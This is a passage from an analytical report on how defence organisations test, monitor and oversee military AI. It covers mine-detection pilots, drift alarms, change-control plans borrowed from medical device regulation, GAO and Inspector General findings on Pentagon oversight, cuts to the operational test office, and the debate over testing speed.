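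The sequential test suits a pass mark for recall. The stop rule for severe failures should not require statistical proof, since stopping a safe aid for a week does far less harm than leaving a dangerous one in use.

### What defence pilots have measured

The US Navy has piloted a system much like the one in this example. In autumn 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, signed prototype agreements with five companies for Project AMMO, according to ExecutiveBiz. Their tools track, change and redeploy the models that underwater drones use to recognise mines. In *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, published by the supplier Domino Data Lab, a naval officer says that teams in an autumn 2023 exercise collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and sent them to operators.

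Officials told Bloomberg in 2024 that the project had halved the time to search the seabed. Missions used ten fewer sailors and took two fewer days, and the time to deploy an updated model fell from six months to less than a week. Sailors still reviewed the images. All five companies moved to production. In April 2025 the programme received $16.5 million and its scope expanded beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). Reuters' *US Navy awards $100m contract for AI-assisted minesweeping system* reports a further contract in 2026 worth up to $99.7 million, as the navy searched for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

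The public figures for AMMO cover speed and staffing but not recall or false alarms. The navy may well have measured both and kept the results secret, since an enemy could use them. Without those results, outsiders cannot tell whether the faster search found as many mines.

A newer pilot covers AI that helps to classify sensitive information. On 5 October 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered a small-scale trial within six months, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The Air Force developed the system, called ACME, and the service's top civilian official runs the pilot. If the pilot succeeds, ACME will eventually become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials now make. By late November, Federal News Network's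 *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) described the system as being rolled out.

There is a good case for trying ACME. An Air Force notice described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the think tank CNAS told DefenseScoop that automation could help but might also misclassify information faster. He also questioned how short the pilot was. If ACME classified one page in 1,000 too low, it would expose 140,000 pages in a backlog that size.

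Six months could be enough to measure that rate, because 3,000 pages are much easier to collect than 3,000 missions. ACME could run in shadow mode on documents that officials classify independently, with a panel to settle disagreements. The gate should use separate counts for pages classified too low and too high, since the first error reveals secrets and the second slows use of the documents. Wallin also warned that an adversary might combine several individually harmless releases to work out a secret. Page-by-page scoring would miss that, so a red team should try to work out secrets from a whole batch.

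### How pilots go wrong

A pilot needs a comparison group to show what the system changed. AMMO's missions might have been shorter partly because crews were more practised or seabeds were easier. The sonar pilot avoids this problem by having each ship sail half its missions without the aid, in random order. Suppose ships pass 400 dummy mines with the aid and 400 without it, and recall is 97% with the aid and 94% without. The margin of error on that difference of three percentage points is about three points, so even a well-designed pilot can only just detect the improvement the navy hopes for.

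A pilot with volunteers can also make a system look better than it will be for other users. Albon (2024) reported in *Air Force's ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months* that early adopters of the Air Force's chatbot came from many career fields. A large number of users shows demand, but volunteers may be better at using the tool, and the number doesn't measure how many errors they accepted. For the sonar aid, keen operators might catch 60% of the aid's misses and ordinary ones 30%. If operators accept every correct mark, the team's recall is 96% in a pilot with volunteers but 93% across the fleet, which is below the 94% that operators achieve without the aid. The navy should therefore choose crews for the pilot at random.

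Some pilots have no one with the power to stop them. A safety officer who reports to the project manager, or a captain who has no spare operator to search by eye, may hesitate to stop a pilot. The navy can check whether a stop would work by rehearsing one during the supervised phase and timing how long each ship takes to return to its old procedure.

Deadlines add pressure to continue. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its leading AI projects to demonstrate progress every month and to have users demonstrate the systems within six months. Such dates can prevent drift and delay, but each demonstration still needs a pass mark to define what result would justify going further.

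A pilot can also become permanent before anyone formally decides it should. The targeting system Maven grew from a 2017 project into a tool that several American commands used in real conflicts. Its contract ceiling rose from $480 million in May 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. Feinberg did not order its conversion into a formal programme until March 2026, partly to ensure "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). Maven's earlier users may have tested it thoroughly, but by 2026 so many commands relied on it that refusing it would have been far harder than in 2017.

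An expiry date makes stopping the default. Permission to use the sonar aid could end after nine months, and crews would then switch it off unless the fleet commander had signed a decision to continue, with the gate results attached.

### Drift, incidents and new tests

After a system enters service, the programme manager needs to know when the old test results no longer apply. DoD requires programme managers to set criteria in advance for new operational tests after fielding. Test strategies must include a plan to monitor changes in design or environment, and testers must make it possible to detect drift promptly.

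Drift can change a system's inputs or what those inputs mean. If ships move to a gulf with coral, the sonar pictures look different, and software can detect that change without knowing where the mines are. If an enemy starts to build mines that resemble local rocks, the pictures may look much the same, but an object that would once have been correctly marked as a rock may now be a mine. Only known targets or later discoveries can reveal this second kind of drift.

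A medical study gives some idea of how much data a drift alarm needs. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) compared batches of patient records from two hospitals, using 34 measurements per patient. With 25 patients in a batch, the drift score was higher for a batch from the other hospital than for one from the same hospital 82% of the time, and with 100 or more it always was. At a threshold fixed beforehand, the alarm caught every change of hospital once batches reached 500 patients, with no false alarms. The alarm detects only changes in the inputs, so it would miss the rock-like mines.

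The navy therefore keeps laying dummy mines after the pilot. If each of the twelve ships passes ten a month, an aid with a recall of 0.93 misses about 8 of the 120. An alarm set at 15 misses a month would go off by chance in about 2% of months if recall stayed at 0.93, and would catch a fall to 0.80 about 98% of the time. The fleet's total could hide a problem on the only ship in the gulf, and ten mines are too few to judge one ship, so a ship in unusual waters needs more dummy mines than the rest.

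Incident reports add information that is missing from the numbers, but only if crews report more than accidents. Afdideh and colleagues note that the US database of harm from medical devices cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because a decline is not a reportable event. Sonar crews should also report late warnings, mines that the second survey found and occasions when they stopped trusting the aid. The navy should share the reports between ships and link each incident to the model version and sea conditions.

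Some events should trigger action before any harm occurs:

| Event | Immediate action | Evidence needed for normal use |
|---|---|---|
| The ship moves to new waters | Run the aid in shadow mode | A trial with dummy mines there |
| The supplier retrains the model | Keep using the old version | The offline trial, then shadow mode on two ships |
| The ship gets a new sonar | Switch off the aid on that ship | A test of the complete system |
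| Intelligence finds a new type of mine | Warn crews and tell them to search the whole picture by eye | A trial with replicas |
| The fleet's drift alarm goes off | Return the aid to shadow mode | The cause and a new measurement of recall |
| A severe failure occurs | Switch off the aid on that ship and save its logs | The cause, a repair and a repeat of the failed case |

Moving a system to new waters should trigger a new check, because a model may perform poorly only in certain places. The U.S. Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, explains that existing software was made for uniform seabeds with little marine life and performs worse in cluttered coastal waters. The guidebook on autonomous systems suggests plotting failures over time to predict when a system will be good enough, but warns that most models used for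 such predictions ignore changes in the environment.

Each ship should keep the last accepted model, and its crew should practise switching back to it. Switching back works only if the new version caused the problem. If the sea or the enemy has changed, the old model may be just as bad. In one of Afdideh and colleagues' simulated cases, the updated model and the model already in use failed their checks at the same time. A navy in that position has to withdraw the aid and search by eye, so operators need regular watches without the aid to keep the skill.

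The navy should also withdraw the aid permanently if nobody can explain a severe failure within an agreed time, or if the aid no longer helps crews find more mines or work faster. These checks cost money, and the guidebook acknowledges that testing after acceptance takes staff and equipment and can disrupt operations.

Automation can reduce the cost of checking a fielded system. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue for *continuous assurance*, in which software constantly checks evidence against thresholds, because occasional audits of documents cannot keep up with AI agents. They compared thirteen audit frameworks and found that these lacked the automation and continuous monitoring that agents require. Their own framework reached the top level of their benchmark, but they designed both the framework and the benchmark. On the minehunters, a program could confirm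 every day that each ship runs the accepted model and that its alarms work. People would still have to judge whether the dummy mines resemble real ones, because every daily check could pass even if they do not.

### Planned changes and the medical model

If the navy repeats the whole pilot each time the model is retrained, an update needed next week to recognise a new mine will take a year to reach the ships. But if it skips the tests, its evidence will apply only to a model the ships no longer use.

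The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a partial solution. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a new device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts: the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data. Once FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, which a December 2022 law allows. FDA can require the manufacturer to notify users if a device does not work as intended under the plan.

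Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, was updated under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the update had to perform no worse than the earlier version in subgroups of patients. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans in only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or about 17%.

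The navy could write a similar plan into its contract. The plan would allow the supplier to retrain the model on images of new seabeds, but not to change the sensor or let the aid stop the ship. Each update would have to pass the offline trial on hidden recordings, which takes days instead of months. It would also have to perform as well as the version the navy first accepted, not just the previous one. Otherwise recall could fall by ten percentage points over ten updates, each of which might look harmless. Afdideh and colleagues' software caught a small loss of this kind when it sent an update for review because the update's recall of sepsis cases was 2.1 percentage points below the first model's, although still above the minimum.

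Several features of the medical system would not carry over to defence. A plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can foresee, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies as a limit even for medical AI. An enemy may design a mine to defeat a particular detection system, a problem that medical scanners do not face with diseases. Hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis later, while a navy may never learn about a mine that its ships missed. A navy also has fewer independent sites for collecting test data and cannot publish an update's weaknesses as a medical manufacturer might. The FDA is separate from both the manufacturer and the hospital, whereas a navy may approve changes to a system that it urgently wants to use.

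The plan therefore needs an emergency route for unforeseen threats. If a new mine appears during a war, the fleet commander could approve an update that has passed only the offline trial for use on two ships for 30 days. Operators would search the whole picture by eye, and a second ship would survey every channel. After 30 days, the ships would return to the accepted version unless the update had passed the remaining tests.

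## Whether defence organisations carry out the checks

A navy may include gates, stop rules and drift alarms in its plan but have no staff available to apply them. Most of the public evidence on whether defence ministries carry out these checks comes from the United States, partly because GAO, the audit office of Congress, publishes its findings. American failings are therefore better documented than other countries', but not necessarily worse.

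### Ten American projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the US Department of Defense applies its policy on responsible AI. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and its officials thought the real number was higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one use each. The uses included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

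GAO asked about six tenets of responsible AI set out in a May 2021 memo by the deputy defence secretary. The tenets stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the department had signalled that projects should follow the tenets, but that a memo lacks the force of an instruction.

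| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Does your organisation's guidance set up an oversight body? | 9 had done this or begun to |
| Does the guidance set up oversight activities? | 7 had taken steps |

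Nine of the ten organisations had at least started to create an oversight body, but at most six of the projects had a requirement that matched the tenets. Setting up an oversight body is easier than writing testable requirements, but without them the body has little to check a project against.

Some of these answers may be less worrying than they seem. A project can have strict accuracy requirements that nobody has linked to the tenets. The four offices that identified no risks may run harmless systems, or they may not have looked for risks. Some projects were also at an early stage, which could explain why three officials did not know about monitoring. But those three projects need to settle the question before they field anything, because a drift alarm depends on measurements that someone has to plan in advance.

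GAO warns that the ten cases cannot represent the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three "don't knows" out of ten would be compatible with a true share of 7% to 65%. The survey relied on officials' own reports, so it cannot show whether any of the ten systems works. The officials answered in the summer of 2025, before the January 2026 strategy redefined "responsible AI".

According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the Marine Corps said it could not use the Pentagon's responsible AI tools in its classified environment, and the Air Force said it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. The Air Force can tackle its problem by securing access rights in future contracts, but the Marine Corps needs someone at the Pentagon to make the tools available on classified systems.

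### Three people out of ten

The department has few people to do such work. In 2023 it authorised ten posts, including one for an AI ethicist, in the division of its AI office that handles responsible AI. By February 2026 it had filled three, or one for every 126 of the department's 378 known uses of AI. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was being restructured. The armed services and agencies carry out the policy, so the division does not have to test each system itself, but they rely on it for guidance and expertise. Officials in the survey told GAO that better access to this expertise would help them.

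The council that coordinates the work across the department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems they thought the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own oversight structure and struggled to find out how others had done it. The council has started meeting again, but it has no charter that sets its duties or how often it must meet, so GAO considers it at risk of another lapse.

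In April 2026, the department had still not finished 29 of the 64 pieces of work in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. GAO recommended that the AI office write a charter for the council and deal with its shortage of staff. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but a GAO representative told NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

An older recommendation better shows how quickly the department acts. GAO had asked the AI office for a timeline to define and identify the department's AI workforce. The department partially agreed, and in August 2024 it planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026. GAO had received no further information by September 2025. The department can hardly work out how many testers it lacks until it knows who its AI specialists are.

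The DoD Inspector General found similar delays in a 2024 evaluation of the AI office. A directive defining the office's role had been due by June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still listed the office's four predecessors as their owners, and the drafts dealt with only six of those documents. The AI office and the department's chief information officer also disagreed about which was responsible for some "digital infrastructure".

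The AI office disputed part of this, saying it already had guidance for carrying out its strategy. The Inspector General closed that recommendation after receiving the final version. GAO cites the directive, so the department has since issued that too. The department has therefore finished some of this work, though late.

The Inspector General also planned to examine how the AI office buys and develops AI. It dropped that part to focus on the missing policies and said it would consider a later evaluation. The published evaluation therefore contains no evidence on whether the office tested what it bought.

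### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because the armed services had been skipping realistic tests of their own weapons. The office sets testing policy, approves the test plans for major programmes, and reports independently to the defence secretary and Congress, but it does not run most tests itself. If a service wants to buy an AI-enabled weapon that has performed badly in trials, DOT&E is supposed to make that known.

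On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require. His memo cut the staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Sources differ on the size of the office before the cut, mainly because some count people and others count posts:

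| What is counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in the office, according to a defence official | 82 civilians and 12 military | 30 civilians, 15 military and 1 leader |
| Authorised civilian posts, according to GAO | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |

The first row comes from Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, which also reports the department's estimate that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The other two come from GAO's review, as quoted in an August letter released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The office lost about half its people by the first count and three quarters of its civilian posts by GAO's. Its list of programmes shrank by only a third, so each civilian post now covers almost six programmes instead of about two. Neither count includes the office's contractor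 support, which the order also ended.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some had to oversee programmes in unfamiliar areas. Troops could therefore receive weapons with what GAO called "undocumented shortfalls" (Breaking Defense, *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 2026).

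Fast purchases get the least attention. The department's *middle tier of acquisition* route skips some of the usual steps to field equipment sooner. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of about 110 such projects in February 2026, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight of them. The route falls outside the office's formal mandate, and GAO asked lawmakers to consider adding it, Defense News reports. The armed services may well test the other 95 or so projects properly, but DOT&E is not checking that they do.

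These figures are not specific to AI, but they matter for it because DOT&E's remaining staff would need skills that few testers have. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of DOT&E's account of the 2025 financial year, says that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics. DOT&E planned to study which expertise the department's testing workforce lacked after the cuts. A study before the cuts would have been more useful because it could have shown which posts to keep.

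The department does not appear to have reversed the reductions. Congress had told DOT&E to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing, and by May 2026 the office had not done so.

### What the British ministry reports about itself

The main public evidence from Britain is the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the work of its Responsible AI Senior Officers. The ministry based the report on the officers' statements about their own organisations.

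Seventeen organisations, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office, had appointed such an officer within a year of the directive on dependable AI. More than half of the ministry's organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. The ministry says its work on responsible AI is at a "formative stage".

The ministry is most believable where it admits problems. Every officer named the supply of suitably qualified people as a challenge in their statement, and the ministry ranks it as the most significant. The officers also wanted more consistent contract terms, without which organisations may duplicate work or fail to recognise a poor product. These admissions are consistent with the outside evidence on contracts and on the difficulty of applying the directive.

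The ministry's favourable conclusions are harder to accept. It states that governance in its organisations matches their level of AI activity, but gives no figures for either. It does not name any system that an officer limited or refused, or say how many systems had a complete assurance case. The officers do not test or certify anything, so even a full set of excellent statements would show that procedures exist without showing that the systems passed their tests.

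An independent auditor with security clearance could sample systems and ask for the evidence behind each statement, much as the navy's auditor asks for the records of 59 sonar images. The ministry could also publish the number of qualified staff alongside each year's statements, so readers can see whether that number grows.

### India and the European bodies

Much less is public about practice in India. The government's summary of the ETAI framework does not name any system that evaluators have assessed, so readers cannot tell from it whether they have done a lot of classified work or very little.

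The European Defence Agency and NATO leave testing to their members, so evidence of whether the checks are carried out would have to come from each country's defence ministry. A country's support for the NATO principles does not show how many testers it employs.

### Whether testing delays useful systems

The American cuts are part of a wider argument about speed. In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth argued that the security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The department now plans to have a new Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 2027, a year after announcing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

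Jones (2025) makes a more detailed case for change in *After DOT&E*, a paper from the Energetics Technology Center. Developers described DOT&E's process as a black box, with long waits and demands for new tests late in a project. Jones grants that some of these demands produced critical insights, but others caused much rework without making clear what evidence would be enough. A large test at the end of development comes too late to help much with software that changes every few weeks.

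GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) argues that the delays programmes often blame on problems found in testing usually come from earlier mistakes that the tests reveal. Programmes start with optimistic assumptions about how well a weapon will perform, and the schedule slips when a trial shows otherwise. If the sonar aid fails on rocky seabeds, the navy loses months to retraining, but the aid would have had the same flaw without the trial.

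Some figures support GAO's view. An earlier GAO study, which Jones cites in a footnote, found significant disputes between DOT&E and fewer than 10% of the programmes it oversaw from 2010 to 2014. Most of these disputes had only modest effects on cost and schedule. In the few larger ones, such as a dispute over shock tests for a new aircraft carrier, GAO judged DOT&E's concerns valid. The study did not measure the total time that tests take, and it predates most military machine learning. It is still better evidence than developers' complaints, because it counted cases across many programmes.

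The department also rewrote its purchasing rules in 2020 to emphasise speed, but the average time major programmes expected to take to deliver a first capability rose from about ten years in 2019 to about twelve in 2025. These averages don't show how much of the delay came from testing, so they don't clearly support either side.

The two sides agree on more than the argument over DOT&E suggests. Jones wants testing to start early and continue throughout a system's life. GAO found that successful companies involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the product and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most of its weapons spending, largely omitted these practices. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends placing operators with developers early, because design changes cost more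 later.

CNAS also suggests ways to save time without losing evidence. Safety rules for test ranges could take into account that a drone has no crew to protect. The department could supply shared, validated simulation tools so that each project does not have to build its own. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose which parts of a product use AI, so that testers do not discover "hidden AI" halfway through a trial. These recommendations support the complaint that some test procedures are wasteful, but CNAS also calls for more contact between testers and developers.

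The order of the American reforms is hard to defend, because programmes lost much of the old oversight before they had the early testing that was meant to replace it. The cuts to the central test office took effect in 2025 and left it with fewer people to send to early meetings. GAO made 13 recommendations to bring testers and users in earlier. The department and the services agreed fully with seven, agreed partly with five and rejected one, and GAO listed all 13 as still open in March 2026. Most of the planned policy changes are due between the end of 2026 and January 2028.

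### Whether use in war teaches faster

Some advocates of speed go further and argue that armed forces should field AI now and learn from using it. War provides evidence that no trial can, especially about how a real enemy responds. Crews also learn quickly which false alarms waste their time. Project AMMO, which uses underwater drones, shows that a navy can deploy an improved model within a week once it knows what to fix.

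But users see some errors much more easily than others. If ships with the sonar aid pass 100 real mines in wartime and their crews find 93, the navy's records may well show 93 mines, all of them found, and the crews will have no reason to complain about the other seven. Similarly, no one will report a truck that a vehicle detector overlooked under trees.

Learning from use also requires someone to collect the lessons, and the American evidence is weakest on this point. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs. GAO had already found that the department did not systematically record lessons from its AI purchases. A force that fields a system early and monitors it closely may well learn faster than one that spends two more years on trials, but without monitoring it would take the same risk and learn much less.

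Early use is easier to justify when errors are visible and reversible, as with software that drafts routine supply orders for a clerk to check, than when a system's misses go unnoticed or it can cause permanent harm. Urgency can justify early use even in the harder cases. If ships must cross a mined strait next week whatever happens, a mine-detection aid tested for only a week may be better than none, provided the operators keep searching the whole picture.

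### What weak testing costs

The best-known examples of harm from weak testing are old. In the 1980s the US Army rushed the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun into production after inadequate tests. According to Jones, in operational trials it misidentified the exhaust fans on a latrine as enemy aircraft and fired at them. The programme ended soon after DOT&E judged the gun ineffective. Realistic firing tests on the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, revealed fatal weaknesses that gentler tests had missed.

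Both cases show that a weapon can get far into development with serious faults that a realistic test finds quickly. They also show the harm of testing late, since the Army had already put the Sergeant York into production. But they are famous because they were extreme, so they can't show how often weak tests lead to such failures.

There is less evidence that weak testing makes users mistrust AI. In its 2022 strategy, the department assumed that responsible AI would speed up adoption by overcoming hesitation. This is plausible, but GAO's survey did not compare how quickly people adopted well-tested and poorly tested systems. The popularity of the Pentagon's chatbots suggests that people will adopt some tools long before anyone has tested them thoroughly, which may cause more problems than reluctance would.

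GAO's warning about the 2025 cuts describes possible effects. Many faults would take more than a year to appear, and with fewer testers, some may never be recorded. The available evidence suggests that independent testing has caused less delay than its critics claim, and that removing it carries a real risk of unknown size. This is a reason to move tests earlier rather than remove them.

### What an outsider can look for

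Members of parliament, journalists and allied buyers rarely see classified test reports, but they can look for signs that a ministry's checks affect its decisions.

An outsider can assess how independent the checkers are by asking who appoints them, who decides their budget and whether they can report bad news without a project manager's approval. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official responsible for research and engineering. This may improve cooperation with engineers, but it places the oversight of responsible AI inside an organisation that also develops technology. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, keeps its legal right to report directly to Congress, but it has lost senior civilians whose rank had put it on more equal terms with the officers in charge of weapon programmes.

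Published results are another sign, and the United States has become less open about them. DOT&E had removed all its public reports from its website by August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Even Jones, who saw the reorganisation as an opportunity, listed transparent reporting of performance among the things it had to preserve. A ministry has good reasons to hide the conditions in which a mine detector fails, but it could safely publish how many AI systems it tested in a year, how many failed, and how many it fielded before the tests were complete.

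The most convincing sign that defence organisations carry out the checks is a system that a ministry refused, restricted or withdrew because of a test. The cancellation of the Sergeant York gun showed that DOT&E's findings could matter, even after the Army had spent years on the project. The Pentagon removed Claude from classified work after a dispute over contract terms, so that case is not such a sign. Neither GAO's survey results nor the British officers' report includes a count of AI systems refused after a failed test.

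If reviewers approve 40 systems in a row, the ministry may be stopping weak projects early, or the reviewers may be approving everything. An outsider can tell which by asking what changed between the first test and the approval. Reviewers who do their job will have a record of narrower operating envelopes, repeated trials and delayed gates. A ministry should not set a target for refusals, since officials could meet it by rejecting a few systems that nobody wanted.
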